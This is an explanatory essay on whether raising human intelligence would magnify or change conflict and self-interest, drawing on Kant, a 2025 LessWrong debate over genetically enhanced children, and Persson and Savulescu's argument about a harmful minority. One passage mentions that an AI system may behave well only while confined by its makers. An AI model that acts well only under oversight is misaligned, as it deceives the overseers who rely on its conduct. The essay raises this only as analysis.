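# Would greater human intelligence magnify conflict and self-interest, or change them?

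## The claim, its rivals and what would tell them apart

Cognitive enhancement is any method that makes a person better at solving problems by thinking, or that produces people who are better at it than they would otherwise have been. Writers disagree about how a large amount of it would affect the way people treat each other. If everyone, or only a few people, gained 30 IQ points, they might have the same disputes and fight them with better tools, or they might cheat less and keep more of their bargains.

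The Oxford philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, place education, caffeine and the World Wide Web on the same spectrum of enhancement methods as drugs and genetic engineering. Reported gains from the drugs of that time were typically only 10 to 20 per cent on some laboratory task, and nobody knew how much of that would carry over to real work. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on whether more intelligent humans would make a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence more likely, takes far larger gains of 30 or 50 IQ points as its working case. It considers the most likely route to them to be reprogenetics, which uses genetic methods in reproduction, such as choosing among embryos or editing them, to influence a future child's traits.

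IQ is a test score scaled so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. A gain of 30 points, or two standard deviations, would lift someone from the average to a score that about one person in 44 now exceeds. If everybody gained 30 points on today's scale, the share of people above 145 would rise more than a hundredfold, from roughly 1 in 740 to roughly 1 in 6. But the scale mostly ranks people, so a score of 130 does not mean 30 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. IQ is also a partial measure. Bostrom and Roache call it an imperfect gauge of general cognitive capacity, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* relies on it largely because it is easy to measure.

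### Ability and disposition

A person's disposition is what they tend to want and do towards others, as distinct from how well they can do it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* leaves kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness out of intelligence, but its broad definition includes wisdom, good judgement and empathy. Empathy is harder to classify than algebra or kindness because it involves both the skill of knowing what another person feels, which a confidence trickster also needs, and the disposition to care about it.

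The idea that ability serves whatever will directs it is old. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that talents of the mind "can also become extremely evil and harmful" when the will that uses them is not good. He applied this even to self-control, arguing that cold-bloodedness makes a villain far more dangerous.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* has an analogy that seems to point the other way. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be a disaster, but one who also had an adult's self-control would do little damage. Self-control makes the child safer because the child has no settled wish to hurt anybody and breaks things on impulse. It makes the villain more dangerous because impulse would spoil the villain's plan. An enhancement that increased patience along with intelligence would make some people less likely to do harm on impulse and others better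 at carrying out harmful plans.

### Disputes that understanding can settle

Whether greater intelligence could end a quarrel depends partly on the kind of quarrel. For example, ten households might share an unpaved lane, where every £100 spent on repairs is worth £30 to each of them. If all ten pay £100, each gets £300 of benefit. But whatever the others do, a household gets back only £30 of its own £100, so it is £70 better off keeping its money, and the lane goes unrepaired. This is a collective action problem, in which each person gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed.

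Residents who understand the trap can get out of it, for example by drawing up a pledge that binds nobody until all ten have signed. A household that refuses then loses the whole repair, so signing is in each household's interest, even if no one has become more generous. But a resident who understands only the arithmetic of their own decision will see more clearly than before that they do best by letting the neighbours pay.

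In a plain conflict of interest, what one side gains the other loses. For example, two sisters inherit their mother's house and each wants to live in it alone. They may understand each other's positions completely and still be in conflict. Thirty more IQ points each would improve their arguments without removing the conflict.

But even here the sisters share an interest in not spending a third of the house's value on lawyers. This is a collective action problem, because either sister gains by hiring a better lawyer, but both lose if both do. Most real disputes combine opposed and shared interests in this way. People who expect intelligence to change nothing tend to focus on who gets the house, while those who expect it to help focus on avoiding the legal fees.

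### A simple model of harm

The harm that a person does to others depends on at least four things: their disposition, their ability, their opportunity, and the resistance that other people put up. As a rough formula,

harm = (disposition × ability × opportunity) ÷ resistance

where disposition stands for the willingness to harm others or to be careless of them. Nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale, and the multiplication is an assumption, but it captures something plausible: a person with no ill will and no carelessness does no harm however able they are, and a malicious person with no access to victims does none either. Take a swindler. He wants other people's savings (disposition), invents convincing schemes (ability), works somewhere that brings him into contact with people who have savings (opportunity), and has to get past bank staff, police and suspicious relatives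 (resistance).

The force-multiplier claim is that enhancing human intelligence would magnify the effects of existing motives and conflicts without changing the motives. "Force multiplier" is a military term for anything that lets the same troops achieve more, and a participant in a 2025 online exchange about genetically enhanced children used it in this sense. On this claim, only ability changes, so a swindler whose ability rose by half would take 50% more.

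Stated this way, the claim also applies to kind people. If a doctor or mediator wants to help, greater ability would increase what they achieve in the same proportion. The claim is a reason for alarm only if the added harm would outweigh the added help. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that a small harmful minority could do enough damage to outweigh everyone else's gains, and they call for moral enhancement, meaning biomedical or other means of strengthening altruism, fairness or self-control.

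*HIA and X-risk part 2* contains another argument, which doesn't depend on malice. An enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable without necessarily making them wiser, and a society that already handles powerful technology unwisely would have more of it to handle.

The claim is weakest on the other terms of the formula, such as resistance, which is largely other people's ability. A swindler who becomes 50% more able gains an advantage if everyone else in town stays the same, but loses it if the bank's fraud department improves by the same amount.

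### Three rival views

Some people reply that greater intelligence would change conduct, through either of two mechanisms. Abler people might come to want different things, for instance because they see more vividly how their actions affect others. Or they might want the same things but find cooperation easier to sustain. Bostrom and Roache mention, in a single line, evidence that fits either mechanism: people of higher cognitive ability cooperate more often in experiments of the prisoner's-dilemma type and seem to give more weight to the future. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two people play many rounds, mutual cooperation can benefit each of them more over time, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

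Kant, who warned about the clever villain, also gave an early account of the mechanism in which motives don't change. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that people could organise a state "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think", in Jonathan Bennett's modernised English. Each devil wants laws for everybody but secretly wants an exemption for himself. Like the residents' pledge, but for a whole country, a good constitution sets these private aims against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such aims.

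In this passage, Kant required only that the devils be able to think. He did not argue that cleverer devils would live in deeper peace, and a devil who wants to exempt himself from the law will presumably get better at finding ways to do it as he gets cleverer. But Kant did expect dispositions to change eventually. He wrote that people believe they would respect the law if they could be sure that others did, and that a government partly gives them that assurance, which makes it easier for them to develop a moral attitude to the law. On this account, better conduct comes before better motives and helps to bring them about.

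Another reply accepts that motives stay the same but denies that any general conclusion follows. Intelligence strengthens both harmful and helpful people, so the result depends on whether attack or defence gains more from it. Suppose the harm a swindler does is proportional to his ability divided by other people's resistance to him. If his ability doubles while resistance grows by a quarter, he does 60 per cent more harm. If resistance doubles while his ability grows by a quarter, he does about 38 per cent less.

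*HIA and X-risk part 2* frames the whole question this way, as a comparison between the activities that enhancement would speed up, and proposes a rule of thumb. Added intelligence greatly speeds up work held back by difficult ideas, but does much less for work held back by persuasion, negotiation or the time people need to take in bad news. The essay therefore suggests that AI research could get ahead of its regulators, as tax evaders sometimes get ahead of the tax office. Its author was collecting every objection to enhancement that might prove convincing and does not believe many of them, so the suggestion is worth checking but carries little weight as a forecast. Cases where the rule favors enforcement are also easy to find. Detectives, for example, would gain more than muggers, because detective work is mostly thinking and mugging involves little of it.

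Still others hold that enhancement would matter little either way, because power depends on other things, such as office, money, loyal followers, weapons and luck. In terms of the formula, they think differences in opportunity are so large that a change in ability makes little difference. Bostrom and Roache grant that many non-cognitive factors play large roles in professional success, though they think that cognitive capacity feeds a loop in which people build up further skills. But powerful people can also use other people's ability. A ruler with ten thousand clever officials does not need to be clever, and a population with higher scores would supply him with better officials even if his own score stayed the same. Enhancement would then magnify what he did with his power, even though that power came from something other than intelligence.

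Magnification and change can also happen together. Suppose that enhancement made people 20 per cent less inclined to harm others but 50 per cent more able to. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, so people would do 20 per cent more harm despite being kinder. If their inclination fell by 50 per cent instead, harm would fall by 25 per cent. Evidence that intelligent people behave better is therefore not enough to settle the matter, because the outcome also depends on how much better they behave and on what happens to the other three terms.

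### What would tell them apart

One test is whether intelligence and harmful dispositions are correlated in living people. Psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct, suits this test because psychologists can measure it by interview or questionnaire. If intelligence doesn't change motives, it should be roughly unrelated to psychopathy, but if it makes motives less harmful, more intelligent people should have fewer of these traits.

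Such correlations may have another cause. A harsh childhood might both lower a person's test score and harden their character, in which case raising the score by editing an embryo would not change their character. The same caution applies to the many good outcomes that Bostrom and Roache associate with high IQ, from better health to a lower risk of dying by homicide.

How people behave when their interests partly conflict is more revealing, because the rival views predict different things. If able people merely exploit their partners more efficiently, that would support the force-multiplier claim. If they cooperate while the relationship lasts but take advantage when it is about to end, cooperation has become easier for them but their motives have probably not changed. If they keep cooperating when they have nothing left to gain, that would suggest a difference in disposition. Political argument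 offers a similar test, since better reasoners might converge on the facts or might only defend their own side better.

Another kind of evidence is how the people who have done harm on the largest scale gained power. If they did so through exceptional intelligence, enhancement looks dangerous. If they rose by other means, the view that enhancement matters little becomes more plausible. This evidence can mislead through selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended badly, as when a list of tyrants leaves out equally clever rulers who harmed nobody.

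It also matters whether everyone is enhanced or only some people, because general enhancement would make people better at resisting others as well as at pursuing their own interests. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access, on the ground that giving enhancement only to the morally good is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. But even open access would enhance people unevenly. With reprogenetics, adults now living would gain little or nothing, and an enhanced generation would grow up under laws that unenhanced elders wrote and enforced. The first users might also be unusual, such as parents with little patience for other people's caution, or governments that defy international pressure against the technology. High intelligence and recklessness could then go together among the enhanced even if neither had caused the other.

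## The 2025 exchange over genetically enhanced children

The remark about a force multiplier comes from LessWrong, a website whose members often write about the dangers of artificial intelligence. In February 2025 a software developer who uses the name GeneSmith posted *How to Make Superbabies* there. The post proposed editing the genes of embryos so that the children would be healthier and much more intelligent. GeneSmith runs a startup that is developing a way to make many such edits at once. Supporters of the plan hope, among other things, that much more intelligent people could work out how to make superhuman AI systems safe, which they doubt anyone now alive will do in time.

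The post drew more than 350 comments. One reader asked how much anyone knew about the genetics of empathy, and suggested that people who were about to create agents more capable than almost any human should first "make them nice". Another thought the plan was starting to sound like AI development, with companies rushing to make systems more capable and putting off "alignment", the work of giving those systems the goals people would want them to have. Commenters kept comparing enhanced children with AI, which blurred their dispute because the main claims on each side were compatible. Critics of the plan mostly argued that enhanced people could be dangerous, and its defenders mostly argued that they would be far less dangerous than AI.

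### Why the critics expected trouble

Their case starts from the fact that people already harm each other. One commenter wrote that history's great villains often believed they were superior to their victims, and that the problem could only get worse if some people really were. The commenter's modern examples included Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics graduate who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and often talked about giving his fortune away. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud, after about $8 billion of his customers' money went missing.

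Bankman-Fried's ability helped him build FTX, but he could misuse the deposits because customers had handed them over and the company had few of the independent directors and accounting controls that normally constrain a chief executive. A less clever man in his position could have spent the same money. The example is therefore better evidence about weak oversight than about intelligence. One reply in the thread also objected that it left out people who are cleverer than Bankman-Fried and have been good for those around them, a problem known as selection on the outcome.

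The critics' most interesting argument is that "we're nice when we're powerless, because we have to be," as one commenter put it. People who work on AI safety give little weight to an AI system's good behaviour while its makers keep it confined, because it then has every reason to behave well. The commenter reasoned the same way about humans, arguing that most people look nice but have never had much power with little accountability. The people a reader meets are also an unusual sample, and humanity might look different to somebody living in Ukraine.

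This is a good reason to distrust everyday niceness as evidence of people's real dispositions, but it does not show that those dispositions are bad. Many people also hold power on a small scale without much supervision. Parents have almost complete control over their babies, and a night nurse may be alone for hours with patients who could not report anything. Some parents and nurses do terrible things, but most do not, even though they could often get away with it, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. It is harder to say whether this restraint would last in someone who ruled a country, because a ruler deals mainly with strangers and must cope with flatterers and rivals.

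The critics then argued that dramatic enhancement would put some people in this unaccountable position relative to everyone else. That would happen only if intelligence led to power fairly reliably. Another commenter doubted that it does, arguing that Hitler was no genius and that American voters do not elect the cleverest candidate. The people who hold others accountable would also have to remain unenhanced themselves.

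When a defender said that no individual could cause as large a catastrophe as AI could, a critic asked what would happen if a group of superbabies found and befriended each other. The critic said their misdeeds would look like the ordinary problems people have with one another, and that "Brainpower would be a force multiplier." A conspiracy is a collective action problem, since each member may gain by informing on the rest. If enhanced people were unusually good at solving such problems, their victims might be helpless against them, but the same skill would help enhanced police officers, voters and neighbours organise against them.

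Critics also pointed out that technologically stronger populations have often conquered, enslaved or displaced weaker ones. One argued that humans give animals little moral weight because they consider them stupid, and that a cleverer kind of human might think the same way about the rest of us. The history of conquest is a good reason to worry about large differences in power, but it is weak evidence about intelligence. The conquerors' advantages were ships, weapons, organisation and often the diseases they carried, and nobody has shown that they were cleverer. Most conquerors were also strangers to the people they conquered, whereas enhanced children would have unenhanced parents, teachers and cousins.

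The fate of other species is in one way more troubling, because it required no ill will. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries. Each hunter gained by taking another bird, though presumably nobody wanted the species to die out.

### What the defenders replied

The defenders' best-known figure is that 99% of people are benevolent or neutral. "Neutral" people may not be generous or helpful, but they do no active harm, even when they have the choice. The commenter who offered the number said in the same sentence that it involved vigorous hand-waving.

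Another defender rejected the idea that enhancement would multiply sadism, because smarter people with more choices do not seem to be any crueller. This fits most people's experience, but the commenter gave no data, and the observation covers only the range of intelligence that exists now. The reply is also too narrow, because greed, ambition or indifference would do enough damage if greater intelligence multiplied them. Bankman-Fried, for example, lost his customers' savings without being a sadist.

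A related reply was that enhanced people would still be people. They would feel fear, love, care, empathy and guilt, need years of care from adults, and learn most of what they knew from an existing culture. The commenter wanted a ban on removing any of these universal human traits, but admitted that defining them would be tricky. An AI system lacks these traits unless somebody manages to build them in. But people who start wars also feel love and fear, so sharing these traits makes inhuman indifference unlikely but doesn't rule out ordinary human cruelty.

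A commenter answered the critic's comparison with animals by noting that people with IQs above 160 have not concluded that people below 100 are morally worthless, so there is little reason to expect a new group at 200 to turn on humanity. The commenter added that most people accept that it is wrong to kill or forcibly sterilise somebody with an IQ of 60, but conceded that ordinary people might seem like animals to someone with an IQ of 1,000.

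In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws that respectable, educated people supported and carried out. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled people. People with IQs above 160 are a poor guide to how an enhanced population would act. On the standard scale they number about one in 30,000, they are scattered among everyone else, and they have never had common interests to defend against the rest of the population.

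The defenders had a stronger argument when they compared a clever person with a machine. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, and nobody can run it on a computer and test thousands of modified versions. GeneSmith considered it a huge advantage of humans over AI that they have no potential for "runaway self-improvement", though this might become a concern over several generations. Another defender thought that raising an ambitious, disagreeable person's IQ from 160 to 195 would not enable them to kill everyone from a bedroom.

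Critics gave two answers. The first was that humans never improved themselves in a runaway fashion relative to apes either, and this "was little comfort for the apes". The second was that governments could cause the acceleration, because the first videos of superhuman six-year-olds might start an international race to produce more of them. Even in such a race, each generation would take about two decades to grow up and begin research, so other people would have time to see what was happening, though they might not be willing to stop it.

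### The estimates and what they count

The commenters traded several other numbers, which look like rival answers to one question but count different things.

| Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 99% | People who are benevolent or do no active harm, even given the choice |
| At least 20% | Americans who would support active efforts to harm the commenter or people the commenter cares about |
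| 90% at most | Apparently, how much of the work of obtaining a well-disposed mind is already done if one starts with a human |
| 5% at most | People who could control an obedient superhuman AI without a risk of suffering on a vast scale |
| 25–30% | People whom another commenter would trust, in practice, with such an AI |

All of these are guesses. A critic lowered the second 99%, a commenter's figure for the share of the work, to 90% because of the number of psychopaths and narcissists. But that is a reason to doubt the first 99%, which was for the share of people.

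The commenter who gave the 20% figure had voting in mind. That figure conflicts with the 99% figure if supporting a harmful policy counts as doing harm. Both could be roughly right if the 99% figure describes how people treat those they meet, since a man may be kind to everyone on his street and still vote for a party that promises to persecute people he has never met.

The estimates are lowest where the imagined power is greatest. A person who would never hit anyone might still be a bad choice to command an obedient superintelligence, with no court or electorate to answer to. We would expect this pattern if the argument about powerlessness were right, but the estimates cannot count as evidence for that argument, because the people who gave them may already have believed it.

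### Cruel people and hostile groups

The critic who attacked the 99% figure said that the two world wars and the genocides of the twentieth century made it easy to refute. This moved the discussion from individuals who do wrong, such as Bankman-Fried and the clever villain, to conflicts between groups. Wars don't require many bad individuals. About nine million soldiers died in the First World War, and most of the men who killed them were conscripts who, if they survived, went home and lived peacefully.

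Suppose that two hostile countries each gain a thousand enhanced weapons designers, all honest, affectionate and devoted to protecting their compatriots. The 99% figure would be too low, because everyone involved is benevolent towards the people around them. Both countries would still end up with deadlier weapons, because the loyalty that makes these people good neighbours also makes them useful in a war. The 99% figure may therefore be an answer to the fear of malevolent superbabies, but not to the fear that enhancement would make group conflicts more destructive.

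The defender accepted that conflict between large groups was worth worrying about, but did not "much see the connection with germline engineering", meaning genetic changes that children inherit. The defender was imagining a few unconventional, technically minded parents with very clever children. The reply is reasonable in that case, but it fails if governments adopt the technology or if enhanced people come to see themselves as a group with its own interests.

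But the wars and genocides the critics cite do not prove their case either. They show that groups of ordinary people can do terrible things to each other, but not that extra intelligence makes this more likely. More intelligent leaders might build better weapons, or they might notice sooner that a war would ruin both sides. We cannot tell from the death toll of past wars which effect would be larger.

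One defender said that many or most people turn out nice without anybody controlling them, and did not particularly expect this to change if they grew up cleverer. A critic restated the argument more carefully, saying that most people are not especially nice to each other by default, but that markets, the rule of law and other institutions let them live well together anyway, and nobody is so much more capable than the rest that they can leave and start their own society. On this view, enhancement without institutional reform would make things worse, because it would weaken the arrangements that keep the peace.

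The disagreement matters for policy. If good conduct comes mainly from character, it should survive a large difference in ability between people. If it comes mainly from rough equality and enforcement, it will survive only if enhancement spreads widely or institutions improve as fast as the people they restrain.

The two sides disagreed less about the comparison with AI than it seemed. The critic who had raised the wars agreed that conflicts among humans do not threaten the whole species as AI might, but thought they would matter much more if AI became safe and obedient, because people could then use it against each other. A defender of enhancement agreed that its dangers deserved attention and objected only to the conclusion that it should not go ahead. Another participant asked for somebody with a good forecasting record to estimate the chance of catastrophe from each technology and publish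 the result for others to criticize, which would have been more useful than more percentages from the participants.

### Whether to wait until personality can be influenced too

An obvious remedy for worries about disposition is to change disposition as well. Several commenters wanted to postpone enhancing intelligence until this was possible, and one wanted to imprison anybody who enhanced a child's intelligence without also selecting for concern for others. They feared the parents most determined to use the technology would be unusually keen on power and dominance.

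The difficulty is that intelligence and personality seem to have different genetics. According to the post's defenders, many of the genetic differences behind intelligence are additive, so if one variant adds a point of IQ and another adds two, a child with both gains three. Personality seems to depend much more on combinations, so a variant might make one child bolder and have no effect on another. Researchers would have to study an enormous number of combinations, and someone who had worked on the project's estimates thought they would need data from at least a few million people. Others in the thread doubted that even intelligence was so simple, because effects that add up in pairs might overshoot when an embryo receives hundreds of edits.

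The Stanford law professor Hank Greely is more sceptical about both. In Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), he said that scientists "know almost nothing about" how to influence either intelligence or personality in offspring. If he is right, the dispute is less urgent than participants in the thread assumed, because nobody yet has a usable method for influencing intelligence that they could withhold.

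Even those who wanted to wait disagreed about how much change would be enough. One critic wanted every enhanced child to be at least five standard deviations above average in empathy and ten below average in sadism. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above average, and nobody alive would be ten below, so the demand amounts to a ban. A defender thought light selection for kindness and wisdom, together with a kind upbringing, would be enough for most children.

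The best argument against waiting came from a critic who thought that learning to edit personality might backfire, and predicted that parents who could do it would "make their kids more ruthless, not less". A defender did not find this at all obvious, and asked whether the critic meant most parents or only a small number. Even a small number would be a problem for the proposal to wait, because the tool meant to make enhancement safe would also be available to parents who wanted ruthless children. Making enhancement safe would require rules about which personalities parents may choose.

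One commenter who favours wide freedom for parents suggested such a rule, using scales like the IQ scale. Parents could not choose to have a child who scores 170 for disagreeableness and 140 for lack of conscientiousness, which the commenter called "most of the way to being a violent psychopath". They could choose 130 and 115, a profile the commenter associates with creative genius. Fewer than one person in half a million would naturally score 170 for disagreeableness, so the rule would leave parents plenty of room to choose a difficult or domineering child. The commenter also expected some bad choices to be corrected over time, as the children grew up and told other parents what had gone wrong. That seems more plausible if the child suffers from the choice than if the child benefits from it by harming others.

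Another objection was that nobody has a good account of what a "better" personality is, and that existing ways of improving character in adults are underused. Commenters also disagreed about timing. Enhanced children would need 25 or 30 years to grow up, and some participants expected AI to transform the world well before that. Supporters of enhancement saw this as a reason to start at once. One opponent preferred to make AI safe first and then use it to design laws for human gene editing, arguing that developers can control an AI in ways that would be illegal brainwashing if used on a person.

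### A friend made ten times more intelligent

An earlier exchange concerned a friend rather than villains or rival groups. In March 2020, the AI researcher Rohin Shah commented on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), a plan for studying what human values are. Shah asked Worley whether the world would be better or worse if one of his friends became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everything except themselves and a laptop.

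Worley expected the outcome to be worse. He argued that people are not very good at achieving their goals, and that their successes and blunders largely cancel out. A much cleverer friend would get more done, so even slight mistakes about how to do good would cause harm. He compared the friend to well-meaning dictators, whose power amplifies their misunderstandings, citing Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of industries. Shah had already said that he would probably doubt either the good intentions of any such dictator or the extent of their power.

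The examples are weak for another reason, which Worley partly conceded. A dictator gains power without gaining judgement, whereas a friend who became ten times more intelligent should also be much better at foreseeing consequences. Worley replied that foresight would probably not improve enough to offset the added risk. He appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But that thesis is about an agent's goals, so it gives no reason to expect a well-meaning agent's foresight to lag behind its effectiveness.

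Suppose the friend in Worley's argument now carries out ten projects a year, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The harm will exceed the good in about 17% of years. If enhancement lets the friend carry out a hundred such projects a year, with no improvement in judgement, the expected benefit rises tenfold and the chance of a harmful year falls to about 2%, because good and bad luck even out over more attempts. If the friend instead still carries out ten projects but each is ten times as large, the chance of a harmful year stays at 17% and the harm in such a year is ten times greater. The average result is still good in both cases, so Worley's pessimism makes sense only if the friend is wrong more often than right, or if a large mistake does more harm than a success of the same size does good, as it would if the mistake could never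 be undone.

Stopping time makes the question harder. If a friend could work for a decade while time was stopped, other people could not correct the friend's errors or even know that anything was happening. That is closer to the unaccountable power that worried the critics of superbabies than intelligence alone would be.

Shah then asked whether Worley would make his friend ten times less intelligent. He thought it would be shocking if humans happened to be at exactly the best absolute level of intelligence, so perhaps Worley's real concern was that friends should be about equal. He asked about the case where everyone's intelligence rose or fell together. Worley answered that he thought humanity would be safer from itself if people were less intelligent, leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids. He pointed out that chimpanzees are not in danger of wiping themselves out because one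 of them wanted a lot of bananas, while clever people built atomic weapons.

Worley worries about the absolute level of human ability, whereas many critics of superbabies worried about a gap between the enhanced and everyone else. Enhancing the whole population would narrow that gap, but by Worley's reasoning it would increase the danger, because more people would be capable of making a very large mistake.

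## Persson and Savulescu's argument about a harmful minority

Worley was afraid of well-meaning people making very large mistakes. The best-known academic argument against enhancing intelligence is about the few people who would cause a disaster on purpose. The philosophers Ingmar Persson, of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, published it in 2008 as *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. Savulescu was an unlikely opponent, having argued earlier that people have a moral duty to provide enhancements that make lives go better. The argument has five steps:

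1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows small groups or even single people to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to do this, but a population of billions is bound to include some of them.
4. Nobody can yet make people morally better on the scale needed to prevent it, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
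5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger, until somebody finds and applies effective moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that if anyone ever develops safe and effective moral enhancement, it should be compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris rejected the first step of their argument and denied that the last step follows from the others.

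The argument requires only a small harmful minority. Persson and Savulescu could accept the guess from the superbabies exchange that 99% of people are benevolent or harmless, because the other 1% of eight billion is still 80 million people. The danger can also come from people who were not enhanced. If a kind, enhanced biochemist finds a quicker way to assemble a virus, the method may come within reach of people who could never have found it themselves. Enhancing only good people would not remove this danger, because their discoveries would spread.

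### How rare attempts add up

Invented numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose that each person capable of causing a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that nobody attempts it is then 0.999999 raised to the power of the number of capable people. With 10,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1%. With a million, it is about 63%, although no individual has become more likely to make an attempt.

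| Capable people | Chance of at least one attempt | Share of attempts defenders must stop to keep the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | None |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that defenders stopped nothing to begin with. If they were already stopping nine attempts in ten, they would have to stop 999 in every thousand after a hundredfold rise in the number of capable people. The share of attempts that succeed has to fall by the same factor as the number of capable people grows.

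A hundredfold rise in the number of people able to build a weapon is plausible, because a gain of 30 IQ points for everybody would produce it if building one took an IQ of 145 and nothing else. The same gain would also multiply the number of people able to work on defence, and a single defence can stop many attacks. A vaccine works against the hundredth attacker as well as the first, and so does a rule that companies must check who is ordering dangerous DNA. But if one attacker finds a way round such a defence and publishes it, the defence may fail against all of them.

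Building such a weapon takes more than intelligence. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories, university-trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and harmed nobody, apparently because its members had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. It is reassuring that motive and money were not enough, but abler scientists might not have made that mistake, as Persson and Savulescu would fear.

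Nobody knows the chance that a capable person would make an attempt. If it were one in a billion, a million capable people would produce only a 0.1% chance of an attempt. Measured rates of psychopathy can't be used to estimate it, because very few callous people want to kill millions. The calculation also wrongly assumes that people act independently. One attack may inspire others, which raises the risk, but an attack that takes five people is much harder to arrange than an attack by one person, because any of the five may go to the police.

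### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu illustrated their first step with the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which a student killed 32 people, most of them within minutes. They thought that one can almost never save 32 lives as quickly. Harris called this absurd. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more people in less time, and in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, helped overpower a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination can save far more. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication still saves lives every year.

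Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people can save lives only when others are already in danger, but can kill without waiting for an emergency. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day, but most people never have the chance to save one. By the estimate they use, a donor in a rich country can save over a thousand lives in a lifetime, but only because other people are desperately poor and good aid agencies already exist. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year World Health Organization campaign that had to reach every country, whereas somebody who released a modified virus in the major airports might kill as many people as eradication saved, in much less time.

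Persson and Savulescu are right that opportunities to kill are more common than opportunities to save lives. But an attack creates the emergency that a rescuer needs, so their argument depends instead on how often somebody stops an attack after the attacker has started planning it. Schuringa's success is relevant to that, although luck also played a part because the bomb had failed to explode properly.

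They also argue that a killing does more harm than a rescue does good. They reason that a life depends on countless conditions, so a murderer can take away the victim's whole future by removing one of them, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many that a future requires. This seems to conflict with their own definition of a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the action. If a lifeguard saves a girl who then lives for another sixty years, the rescue gives her the same sixty years that a murderer on the beach would have taken from her.

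The same reply applies to what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris pointed out that someone who kills a madman just before he sets off a doomsday machine saves the world as fast as the madman would have destroyed it. They objected that the rescuer doesn't guarantee that life will continue, because another madman or an asteroid might end it later. But in that case the first madman would also have taken away only the time that was left. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years, stopping him saves all the years he would have taken.

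The house of cards illustrates the defender's task better than the size of the loss, because defenders have to watch every weakness an attacker might choose. How much this matters depends on the weapon and changes over time. Persson and Savulescu wrote that vaccinating civilians against Ebola was impractical because the experimental vaccine had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019, European and American regulators approved a vaccine that people can take in advance, but there is no comparable defence against a nuclear explosion in a city.

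Their argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that, in at least one field, science will help attackers more than defenders and enhancement will widen the gap. This premise is narrower than the general claim that harming is easier than helping, which the argument doesn't require. Only evidence about particular weapons and defences can support it. The claim that a huge population includes some would-be mass murderers is also empirical, but much safer, since such people have existed. The rest of the third step is arithmetic. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that enhancement has one bad effect, which could be smaller than its good effects.

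### Disasters that nobody intends

In a later paper, *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) add a danger that involves no malice. They argue that our moral feelings still suit the conditions of most of human history, when people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their neighbours and the near future. We care about our families, our friends and anyone suffering in front of us, but not much about strangers far away. A hundred sufferers do not move us a hundred times as much as one. We also give too much weight to what will happen soon, and feel responsible for harm only in proportion to our own part in causing it. If many people occasionally walk across a lawn, they will ruin it together, but none of them will feel responsible.

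Climate change involves all of these weaknesses, because each person contributes very little and most of the victims are distant strangers or people who will live in the future. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) groups it with antibiotic resistance and the spread of animal diseases to humans as disasters that come from apathy, and contrasts them with nuclear and biological weapons, which people built to destroy.

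These are collective action problems, like the unpaved lane. Governments can try to cut emissions through a conditional pledge like the residents', although there are nearly 200 of them and they are harder to hold to a promise. But people not yet born can't sign a pledge, refuse to sign one, or offer anything in return. However well the living understood their own interests, they would have no selfish reason to protect people born after they die. Persson and Savulescu's case for changing motives is strongest here, because better bargaining among the living would still leave out the unborn.

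Even so, greater ability could help without changing motives, by making the right choice cheaper. If an engineer cut each household's share of the lane repairs from £100 to £25, less than the £30 it gets back, every household would gain by paying, even if it cared nothing about the neighbours. Similarly, the cost of solar power fell by more than four-fifths between 2010 and 2020, and many people now install panels just to get cheap electricity. This doesn't work for every problem, since some protection for future people will always cost the living more than they get back.

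### The cost of waiting

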